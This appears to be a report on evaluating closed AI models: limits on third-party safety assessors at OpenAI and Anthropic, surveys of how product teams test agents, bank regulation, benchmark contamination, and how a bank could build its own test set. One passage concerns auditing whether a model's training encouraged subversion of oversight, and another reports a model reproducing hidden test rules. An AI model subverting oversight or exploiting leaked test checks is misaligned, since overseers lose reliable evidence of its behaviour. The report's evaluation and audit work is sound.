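Critics quickly objected to the conditions. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. An employee with a safety complaint might still hesitate to talk if the company would hear about the conversation first.

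Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to retreat from quietly. Korbak knew the earlier work well, but he was not a neutral observer, because OpenAI had since fired him and two other safety employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors, but agrees that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

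### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's announcement, which had promised access to selected public and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data and monitoring systems, as well as contact with researchers.

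Nightingale wrote in a memo that the announcement fell short of Altman's pledge, and that the access offered was less than the announcement had promised and "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had previously said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

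Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called the description a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo", and said he was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision still under discussion. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told Axios that OpenAI had acted on safety and not just talked about it.

The two sides may be describing the same offer. Meinke was talking about the full scope and Chen about initial access, which OpenAI could widen later. The talks are continuing, and it isn't clear from the public statements which description is fairer.

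But if Meinke is right, Nightingale's conclusion is hard to avoid. Records from one part of one model's training could help Apollo judge whether that part encouraged subversion, but not whether other parts did. They would also contain little or nothing about how models behave when OpenAI's staff use them. At least one of the four claims would then go unexamined, and the others would be only partly tested.

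Apollo could complain in public partly because its agreement allows it to explain the conditions and limits of its work. The 2025 contract extracts treated the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an assessor bound by them might have had to stay silent or leave.

### The case for limits

Anthropic cites the familiar risks of misuse and lost trade secrets. Its stated reason for redacting METR's evidence also has some merit on safety grounds. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could help every other developer do the same, though redacting it also protects Anthropic's lead.

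Even access under a confidentiality agreement has drawbacks for developers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that people working on site are likely to come across more secrets than remote testers, sometimes by accident. They suggest vetting these people, supervising their work and restricting what they take away. Hosting them also takes up staff time and may delay other work, so a developer could reasonably want to start with limited access.

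Review before publication also has a legitimate purpose, since assessors make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. Apollo's terms come closer to this than OpenAI's 2025 contracts did, because under them OpenAI can request redactions but can't object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. The extracts from the 2025 contracts concern a different kind of project, testing before release, so the comparison is only a rough sign of progress.

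OpenAI also told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluations. That is largely fair for a practice that began in March 2026, but the AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions that assessors can start from. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its pilot. The lack of an industry standard would not explain why OpenAI offered less than its own announcement described, if that is what happened.

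### What binds developers

Most of this access depends on promises. Anthropic and other companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its pilot fulfills its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. If he is right, a company can keep the pledge while giving much less than employee-like access.

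Some developers also have legal duties. Charnock and colleagues cite two sets of rules, including Illinois' SB 315, a 2026 law that requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. These developers must also hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law. Such an audit could find that a company had failed to follow its own framework, but a company with a weak framework might still pass.

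In the European Union, companies that choose to sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can do this when it lacks the information to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. Unlike METR and Apollo, the Commission doesn't need an invitation, but its power is for particular investigations, not routine inspection of every model.

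### What reaches a customer

The bank takes no part in these arrangements, so it can't read METR's unredacted evidence or the version of Transluce's findings that goes to OpenAI's safety committee. Like most customers, it will see only the published reports, which are mostly about things other than what it needs to know. For example, METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's research is moving doesn't help the bank judge whether Claude applies a lending policy correctly.

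The reports can still help the bank choose a supplier. If an assessor finds gaps in a developer's monitoring, customers have a reason to ask what the developer has done about them. A developer that accepts public criticism from its assessors also gives some evidence of good faith. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters a great deal to the public, but it matters little to the bank because the bank can't buy those models.

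Before turning to the conclusions of such a report, the bank should check which models the assessors examined and when, what access they asked for and didn't get, who paid them, and whether any redactions affected the result. A finding of no problems in one model's training is weak evidence about a different model, or about the routers and classifiers between the model and the bank.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, as models, surrounding software and users' behaviour change. They want every audit to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when one of them no longer holds. Until auditors do this, the bank has to check the date and model name in the report against the service it is using now, and test for itself how that service handles its loan applications.

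## Surveys and rules: how organisations check models they cannot inspect

Many organisations, like the bank, rely on a closed model that they have to check for themselves. Two groups of researchers asked people who build products on such models how they do this. Three quarters of the teams interviewed in one study had no fixed set of test cases, and nearly everyone in the other had trouble turning test results into improvements. Financial supervisors have begun to write guidance on this, but most of it is very new and little of it is binding yet.

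### How teams test their AI agents

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task in several steps using tools such as search. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 17 of which used closed models, and ran an online survey. The survey drew 306 responses, and the main analysis uses the 86 about systems in regular use or on trial with real users.

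Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set (a curated set of tasks with expected answers). They relied on user feedback, monitoring of the live system and A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to different users and compare the results. Of the other five teams, one built a benchmark set from scratch and had experts label the right answers, while four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs, support tickets and old test cases.

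The teams gave practical reasons for not having a benchmark. Regulated fields offer little public data, and collecting and labelling it privately can take months. A company that adapts its product to each client would need a different test for each one. Sometimes the right answer is also not known until later. One team's agent helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers, and the team learns of a mistake only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed. The bank has an advantage over these teams because it has 400 past applications with known answers.

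People do much of the checking. Of the 31 survey respondents who described their methods, 74% had experts, operators or users check the outputs, 52% used a model judge (a language model that grades another model's output) and 42% used fixed rules. Pan and colleagues write that 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure counts everyone who used human evaluation, whether or not it was their main method. Every interviewed team that used a model judge also used human reviewers. In two of these teams, experts reviewed the answers the judge was least confident about, plus a random sample of the rest.

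Checking every output by hand can be a sensible alternative to a benchmark. If a bank's loan officer reads each application anyway, a wrong answer from the model may waste only a few minutes. But the bank won't learn the model's error rate unless someone records the officer's corrections, and it can't find out before an update whether the new version will do worse. Some teams had already fitted their prompts and tests so closely to one model's behaviour that a newer model broke the system, and they had to run the old model alongside the new one. With a closed model, that works only until the provider withdraws the old version.

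The 75% figure is rough. Even if the 20 teams were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 51% to 91%. The sample was not random, because the researchers started with their own professional contacts and recruited survey respondents through Berkeley-linked events and social media. The direction of the bias is hard to tell. Teams with friends in AI research may test more than most, but companies with the strictest procedures may also be the least willing to discuss them. Pan and colleagues recommend treating the results as qualitative evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The researchers also relied on what teams told them and did not inspect the systems.

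### Ten ways of checking a product

The second study, *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), gives a closer view of the daily work. The researchers interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025. Their employers ranged from firms with fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies, in fields including health, law and education. Most used existing models through an API. The researchers grouped what they heard into ten practices.

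| Practice | What it involves | Participants (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| "Vibe checks" | Trying the system informally and judging the replies by feel | 12 |
| User feedback | Ratings, interviews and watching people use the product | 17 |
| Expert evaluation | Repeated review by specialists, such as lawyers | 15 |
| Automated tests | Standard scores, public leaderboards or model judges | 13 |
| Extracting criteria | Turning a vague aim such as "engaging" into something to check | 14 |
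| Choosing metrics | Picking measures that the team can explain and act on | 14 |
| Systematising | Turning one-off tests into reusable tools | 11 |
| Alignment work | Getting colleagues to agree on what they are evaluating | 13 |
| Documentation | Keeping test data, prompts and reasons for decisions | 6 |
| Advocacy | Persuading the organisation to pay for evaluation | 10 |

Some vibe checks are fairly orderly. A designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same prompt for different characters, read the replies aloud and scored each out of ten in a large spreadsheet. Automated tests were less popular than their place in the table suggests. Several teams looked at public leaderboards when choosing a model, but none ran a comprehensive public benchmark on its product, and one participant called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for that purpose. Only three actively used model judges.

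Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks are a necessary response to how language models behave, and that better metrics won't remove the need for them. This is convincing for the early stages, when a team doesn't yet know what can go wrong. One participant noted what he disliked about a model's stories and turned the notes into criteria for later tests. But informal checks usually cover too few replies to show that failures are rare.

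Earlier studies found much the same reliance on human judgement. Van der Maden and colleagues describe a study by Zhou and colleagues from before the language model boom that began in 2022. In it, 71% of practitioners trusted manual inspection over automated methods. A later study by Nahar and colleagues at Microsoft drew on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Teams there put 76.6% of their effort into manual testing, and only 36.3% had proper ways to evaluate their systems. Microsoft is only one company, but it has plenty of money and engineers, so a shortage of resources can't be the whole explanation.

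### Results that teams can't use

Seventeen of the 19 participants said they had test results but did not know what to change, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. Sometimes the result was too vague. A young Black woman told one team that its chatbot seemed patronising. The team accepted this but could not tell from her comment whether to change the tone, the length of the replies or the chatbot's persona.

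In other cases the result was precise but had too many possible causes. A typical product has a prompt, a model, several settings and a retrieval step, which finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Any one of these, or several together, can cause a wrong answer. One participant pointed out that a score of 4.6 out of ten is little help to a team that doesn't know what produced it.

The closed model seems to explain only part of this. Suppose the bank's software looks up the relevant clause of the lending policy and sends it to the model with each application, and the system gets 30 of the 400 test cases wrong. The bank can find the likely cause in steps:

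1. It pastes the correct clause into the prompt by hand for those 30 cases. If the errors disappear, the retrieval step was probably at fault.
2. If they remain, it rewrites the instructions and tries again.
3. If that fails too, it sends the same prompts to another developer's model.

At each step the bank should repeat the calls, since answers vary. It should also rerun some of the cases the system got right, since a change that fixes one answer can break another. A team with the model's weights would have to do most of the same work, because the prompt and retrieval step are outside the model.

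When all three steps point to the model as the cause, the bank can change its prompt or switch models, but it can't see why this model misreads the clause and usually can't retrain it. Anthropic needed both activations and training data to trace why an early Claude model tended to reply in the wrong language. With a closed service, the provider may also have changed something between two test runs that the bank can't examine. The bank can reduce this problem by running the old and new prompts at the same time.

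Van der Maden and colleagues mention API access only as part of one of several factors. Companies that build on someone else's general-purpose model can't tailor it to their task, and they can't tell from a good score on a general benchmark how well it will do that task. The interviews don't measure how much each factor contributes.

Lack of access explains only part of the gap. One participant asked whether her company would withdraw a product that scored badly, and nobody answered. Another described teams that heard about faults late in development and launched anyway, and then nobody wanted to pay for repairs. The bank could avoid this by deciding before each test at what score it would stop using the model.

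### What US supervisors expect of a purchased model

Banks bought statistical models from vendors long before they used chatbots, and supervisors have guidance on checking them. On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but says its principles still apply. The bank or an outside party should validate the product. The bank should learn what it can about the model's design and development data, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it. The regulators accept that, for some models, comparing them with other models may be more practical than assessing the underlying theory.

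The bank's loan model falls outside this guidance. A footnote excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance would still cover a credit-scoring formula bought from a vendor. For the systems it excludes, the regulators leave each bank to work out suitable controls from its general risk practices. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the matching bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

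The bank could still follow the guidance voluntarily. The table shows how far it would get with a closed language model.

| What the guidance describes | What the bank could do |
|---|---|
| Understanding the vendor's design and development data | Read the developer's published documents, which rarely say much about training data |
| Comparing outputs with real outcomes | Compare the model's answers with correct decisions on past applications; the bank can't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid |
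| Benchmarking to other models | Send the same applications to a second developer's model |
| Ongoing monitoring | Rerun the 400 cases regularly and compare the answers with stored ones |
| Documenting and evaluating customisation | Record every change to its own prompts and settings, and test each one |

Most of these checks are possible, and the main exception is the one that depends on the developer. The guidance also recommends looking at risk in aggregate, including cases where several models rely on the same data or methods. This applies well to closed models, because if the bank used one model for loans, fraud alerts and letters to customers, a single change by the developer could damage all three.

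The Federal Reserve guidance does not discuss a plan for leaving a vendor. The bank still needs one because providers withdraw snapshots and a replacement may fail the bank's tests. If the bank already uses a second model for comparison, it would have a head start on finding a replacement. The regulators cover third-party risk more generally in separate guidance. According to the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), a new version of that guidance is still a proposal. The agency published it in September and extended the comment period in November.

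Even the April guidance has limited force. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

### Guidance for examiners

An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objected that the exclusion of generative AI left bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had nevertheless begun asking about AI during routine examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape's *State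 bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

The federal response came on 4 November, when the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework for the agency's examiners. The name is misleading, because the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, along with their promise and growing capabilities. The framework is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out, and it lists credit decisions among the uses examiners may look at. Its sixteen components include testing, performance monitoring, documentation and vendor risk.

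The OCC suggests that controls should depend on what could go wrong, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. By this reasoning, the bank's model needs much stricter checks if it refuses applicants by itself than if it gives a loan officer a second opinion.

The OCC's framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. It therefore doesn't require a bank to have a benchmark, though an examiner can use it to ask how the bank tests its model. The OCC expects to revise the framework regularly. In April, the regulators promised a formal request for information on how banks use AI. The OCC had not listed one among its bulletins by 2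 December, though it could have published one elsewhere.

### Singapore's broader guidelines

Singapore's approach is more comprehensive. On 7 October 2026 its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines that cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle take effect in October 2028.

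CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that financial institutions in Singapore will be responsible for the AI used in their services even if a third party developed or operates it. They can adapt their approach to their own risks, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) describes the November 2025 draft, which listed testing, human oversight and arrangements for third-party AI among the life-cycle controls. If the final guidelines kept these controls, institutions have until October 2028 to put them in place.

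In March 2026, MAS also released a practical handbook with case studies, which a consortium including banks and insurers helped to develop. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 about further guidance that AI agents may need.

| Text | Covers generative AI? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
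| US guidance on model risk, April 2026 | No | Current, but not enforceable |
| OCC framework for examiners, November 2026 | Yes | Current, but sets no expectations for banks |
| MAS guidelines, October 2026 | Yes, including agents | Issued; take effect in October 2027 and October 2028 |

### Between the guidance and the practice

The teams in the two studies mostly did less than these texts describe. US regulators want banks to compare a purchased model's outputs with outcomes and to monitor it over time, while 15 of the 20 agent teams had no set of cases with expected answers. Those teams were not necessarily breaking any rule, since many were not banks, all the interviews took place before the 2026 texts appeared, and the US guidance doesn't cover language models. Finance was one of the most common fields in the survey by Pan and colleagues, but they don't report separately how the financial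 firms tested their systems.

The survey suggests that builders worried more about technical performance than about rules. When asked to rank the challenges of developing an agent, 38% of respondents put technical performance first, 17% compliance and 3% governance. But most respondents were people who build systems, and a bank's risk department might have ranked the challenges differently.

Practice may also have changed since the fieldwork. Teams that named their models in the interviews were using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, all of which newer models now outperform. In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Newer models can work alone for much longer, which makes it harder for people to check each step. These models can also help to write and run tests, so teams may have become better at testing.

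Neither the interviews nor the rules show whether an organisation's checks catch errors. An examiner could learn more by asking a bank for its test cases, its latest results and a record of what it changed after its last bad result.

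## Internal benchmarks: how they are built and what they show

A bank has to build its test cases before it can show them to an examiner. Many companies rely on published scores instead, which is cheaper. Ganhotra (2026) writes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that AI labs promote new models with coding scores and that companies use the same scores to decide which tools to buy. But a model can get a high published score because it has seen the questions before, or because its developer chose which result to publish. Some tests have also become too easy to distinguish between good models.

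### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The clearest evidence comes from open-weight models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not yet had the training that turns a model into an assistant, on 20 public benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions and answers from the same tests, although none of these were in its input. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, along with the official solutions, and in one case it copied a typing error.

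When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This correction is harsh because the model could probably have solved some of those questions anyway. But two of the other models lost less than two points, so a model can score well without leaked questions.

Some finished models also seem to have information about the contents of hidden tests. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents, is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The task doesn't mention vocal ranges, but when the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, the list included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. When the model was solving tasks, its output included hidden rules on 9 of 63, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

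The same paper measured how much models depend on familiar questions. It used 89 coding tasks from DeepSWE, a public benchmark, and a slightly modified version of each from MaxxBench. One typical modification requires lowercase filenames. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks but 68.0% of the modified ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The modified tasks may be somewhat harder, and a developer could also produce such a gap by training on similar tasks without using the test itself. Either way, a buyer who relied on the 83.8% would have expected too much.

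Both of those models are open-weight. For closed models, VentureBeat reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro, an older coding test, and zero on DeepSWE, which was new at the time. This gap is weaker evidence of contamination because the DeepSWE tasks are also much harder.

### Looking for contamination from outside

Most methods for detecting contamination need token probabilities, which many closed models no longer return. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, developed a method that needs only the model's text. It works in four steps:

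1. The auditor takes a document from the test set, cuts it off at some point and asks the model to continue. The auditor notes whether the next token is the one in the original.
2. The auditor repeats the request with extracts from three similar documents from the same test set placed in front.
3. The auditor does this at 16 points in each of 100 documents, which takes up to 3,200 calls.
4. The contamination score is the number of predictions that went from right to wrong, divided by the number that changed in either direction.

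The idea is that adding example extracts helps a model predict text it has never seen, but makes its predictions worse when it has memorised the text. In one illustration, a small model was tested on a patent document it had seen in training. The extracts corrected 2 of its predictions and spoiled 11, for a score of 11/13, or 0.85. On a newer patent it had not seen, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1, for a score of 0.09.

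The method worked well on 11 open base models whose training data is known. When a collection of text that a model had seen was compared with one it had not, the seen collection scored higher about 95% of the time. The method mostly failed on five commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant would instead of continuing the text, so they produced the expected token at only about 1% of the points. The results for one Kimi and two DeepSeek models did not clearly separate old text from text written in 2026.

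MMLU, an exam that has been on the web for years, looked no more contaminated than new material on any of the five models. This doesn't rule out contamination, because a very capable model already predicts most of the tokens in such text correctly, and the score depends on the few predictions that change. The method also requires the auditor to write the start of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow for newer models.

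A simpler test has given some evidence about closed models. The tester hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model for its exact wording, which is hard to work out from the question alone. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly written problems, so the models' training data probably included some of the older questions.

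Even so, public scores are not always inflated. *GIM* (2026) describes a benchmark whose public and private halves ranked 47 model configurations almost identically (correlation 0.97). A buyer can't tell from a score alone whether it is inflated, as on HumanEval, or not, as on GIM.

### Choosing which result to publish

Even without contamination, a developer can get a misleading score by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites evidence that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public comparison platform before one release. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

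The highest score among many model variants tends to be too high because of chance. Suppose 27 variants each have a true accuracy of 90%. On a test of 400 questions, chance typically moves a score by about 1.5 points. If it affected each variant independently, the highest of the 27 scores would be about three points too high on average. Real variants of one model make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related variants need the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. Outsiders don't know how many variants were tested or how similar they were.

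Even without this problem, many differences between neighbouring models on a leaderboard are small enough to be due to chance. Yang and Chen found this for 391 of the 394 neighbouring pairs they checked on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking.

*GardenBench* (2026) points out that developers can also leave out the benchmarks on which a model does badly. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) says that developers report most scores for leading models themselves, and that independent checks follow weeks or months later. However, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared nine benchmarks that leading labs had reported with ten they had not, and found no statistically significant sign that developers had tuned their models to the reported ones or published selectively. With so few benchmarks, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it predates the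 models in the leakage study.

Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that includes checks for leaked questions and a second score on a cleaned set of questions. That would help buyers judge coding tools, but it wouldn't make the questions more similar to loan applications.

### Tests that have become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when several models score near the maximum and their scores no longer show which is better. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks, according to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026).

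The latter paper tried to learn more from easy tests by looking at how models reach their correct answers. A language model compared pairs of transcripts, and the researchers used its judgements to predict how well each model would do on harder questions. The prediction error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model was as good as the average earlier one. The method is unlikely to help the bank, however, because providers of closed models withhold the models' reasoning, and hiding it made the error three to four times larger in three of the four subjects.

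A high score on a sound and difficult test may still be a poor guide to how well a model will do a particular job. SWE-bench Verified counts a code change as a success if it passes automatic tests, but METR (2026) found that the software's maintainers would reject many of the changes that pass. The bank would face a similar problem if it chose a model for its lending department because the model scored well on a law exam.

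### Building the bank's benchmark

The bank should sample its cases at random from a recent period, because the cases staff remember tend to be unusual. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025), written by three Google employees, recommends private cases collected after the model's training cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra that means after April 2026, although the date matters less for loan applications than for material that was once on the web. Before using the cases, the bank has to remove anything that gives away the answer, such as an officer's note that reads "declined". It should add cases from small groups, such as applicants paid in a foreign currency, and report those separately so that they don't distort the main score.

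Next, the bank should write the scoring rule, before anyone sees the model's answers. Even for a yes-or-no question, the rule has to cover other responses, because a model may refuse to answer, ask for more information or say "yes, if the income is confirmed". The simplest rule is to count all of these as wrong when the application is complete. The set should also include some incomplete applications, for which the right answer is to ask for more information. Otherwise, a model that always gives a firm answer would look better than it is. The bank should count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately, because a wrong approval may cost the bank money, while a wrong refusal harms the applicant.

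Two loan officers then label every case without seeing each other's answers. The share of cases on which they agree can be misleadingly high. If each officer approved 95% of applications at random, they would still agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. If the two officers each approve 60% of the cases, pₑ is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If they agree on 376 of 400 cases, or 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.88.

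A third officer can settle the remaining 24 cases. Dropping them instead would make the score too high, because models are also likely to go wrong on borderline applications. If the officers disagree much more often than this, the lending policy is probably unclear, and the bank should fix the policy before it tests any model.

The bank also has to fix the exact model version, the instructions, the policy text and settings such as reasoning effort. Otherwise it can't tell whether a change in the score comes from the model or from its own software.

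Staff need cases for trying out different instructions, separate from the test cases. If they revise the prompt 20 times and keep the version that does best on the 400 test cases, they repeat Meta's selection on a small scale. The bank could set aside another 100 old applications for this work and keep the 400 secret from the people who write the prompt.

Running each case once is not enough, because a model's answers can vary. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model did so on 92.4% of the questions. Harder questions make consistency less likely. If a model has a 90% chance of getting a borderline application right, its chance of doing so five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The bank could run every case five times and record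 both the average score and the cases where the answer changed. For the margin of error, these still count as 400 cases, not 2,000.

The bank should choose the pass mark before it sees the results, and the accuracy of its own loan officers is a natural starting point. Because of sampling error, a test score of 90% is too low for the bank to be confident that the model is right on at least 90% of applications in general. With 400 cases, the model would need to get about 371 right. Some errors, such as approving an applicant whose income is below the policy's minimum, may need a much stricter limit.

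After that, the bank reruns the test before every update to the model or to its own prompt, and at regular intervals in between, because some changes come without notice. It should keep all the answers and compare them case by case, since two versions could both score 90% and still disagree on dozens of applications.

The cases go out of date when the lending policy changes, and they become less useful once every model gets them right. Rudd and colleagues warn that consistently high scores may indicate a weak test. The bank might replace a quarter of the cases each year and run the current model on both the old and new sets, so that it doesn't mistake an easier test for a better model.

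### What the provider learns from the test

Each run sends the bank's test questions to the provider. The contract determines what the provider may store and whether it may train on the text. *M-GATE* (2026), which describes a language benchmark with a private test set, lists two protections that other researchers have proposed: withholding or encrypting the test data, and demanding that providers promise not to train on it. The bank can't encrypt an application that the model has to read. It can ask for the promise but would struggle to check whether the provider kept it, because known methods of detecting contamination don't work reliably on closed models.

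The risk is smaller than with a public benchmark, because the provider gets the questions without the answers. A developer could work out the answers, but it has little reason to do so for one bank's loan applications. It is more likely to train on the questions by accident, and they would help the model less without the answers. The bank should therefore keep the answers on its own computers and score the replies with its own program. If it asked a closed model to grade the replies, it would normally have to send that model the correct answers too.

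The bank can also keep a reserve of, say, 100 cases that it has never sent to any provider. If a new model does much better on the 400 used cases than on the reserve, the bank has reason to suspect that the used cases have leaked. This check is crude, because chance alone can produce a gap of up to 6.6 points for a model that is right about 90% of the time. The reserve is also no longer secret once the bank has sent it to a provider, so the bank should save it for an important decision.

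*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) checked for leaks in another way, by comparing models with different training cutoffs. The benchmark's creator kept the questions, answers and source documents off the public web until release, so an unusual advantage for models trained after that date would suggest a leak. The bank could make the same comparison using the dates on which it first sent its cases to each provider.

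### Comparing two models

Suppose the bank has done all this and tests two models. Model A gets 360 of the 400 cases right (90%), and model B gets 368 (92%). The bank might then want to switch to B.

The first step is to work out how uncertain each score is. If a model gets a share p of n randomly sampled cases right, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For model A, this is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/400) = 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points either way, so its true accuracy on applications like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 93%. Rudd and colleagues give this formula rearranged to find the number of cases needed for a chosen margin. The bank would need about 3,460 cases to narrow the margin to one point.

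Both models answered the same questions, so the bank can compare them case by case, and the overlap between their margins doesn't settle the comparison.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 340 | 20 | 360 |
| **A wrong** | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| **Total** | 368 | 32 | 400 |

The 340 cases that both models got right can't help the bank choose between them, and neither can the 12 that both got wrong. All the evidence is in the other 48 cases, where B was right 28 times and A was right 20 times. The difference in score is (28 − 20)/400, or 2 points. Its margin of error is:

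1.96 × √(28 + 20 − (28 − 20)²/400) / 400 = 0.034

B's advantage is therefore 2 points, plus or minus 3.4. The true difference could be anything from 1.4 points in favour of A to 5.4 points in favour of B. Comparing the results case by case gives a more precise estimate than treating them as two separate samples, which would have given a margin of 4.0 points.

If a fair coin toss decided each of the 48 cases, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 20 would occur about 31% of the time. The split would have to be about 32 to 16 before chance became an unlikely explanation by the usual 5% standard.

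The bank can't yet conclude that B is better or that the two are equally good. If B really is 2 points better and the models keep disagreeing on 12% of cases, the bank would need about 2,350 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Labelling that many may cost more than a 2-point improvement is worth.

Reading the 48 cases is more practical. If most of B's mistakes are unnecessary refusals and most of A's are approvals that break the lending policy, that difference may matter more than the total. The bank could then test whether the pattern holds in new cases of that kind rather than rely on the original 48, because people can find a pattern in almost any small set of errors. If there is no such difference, the bank can reasonably choose based on price or the trouble of switching.

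### Seven companies' work as a test

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, worked with seven companies to build 94 tasks from real company work, spending about a month with each company. Companies often couldn't describe their own tasks accurately at first. A clinical data company asked for help "converting Word documents to JSON", a format for structured data, but the researchers learned in meetings that the job required four stages of reasoning about the timing and rules of a medical trial. Each company's tests then went through three or four rounds of revision.

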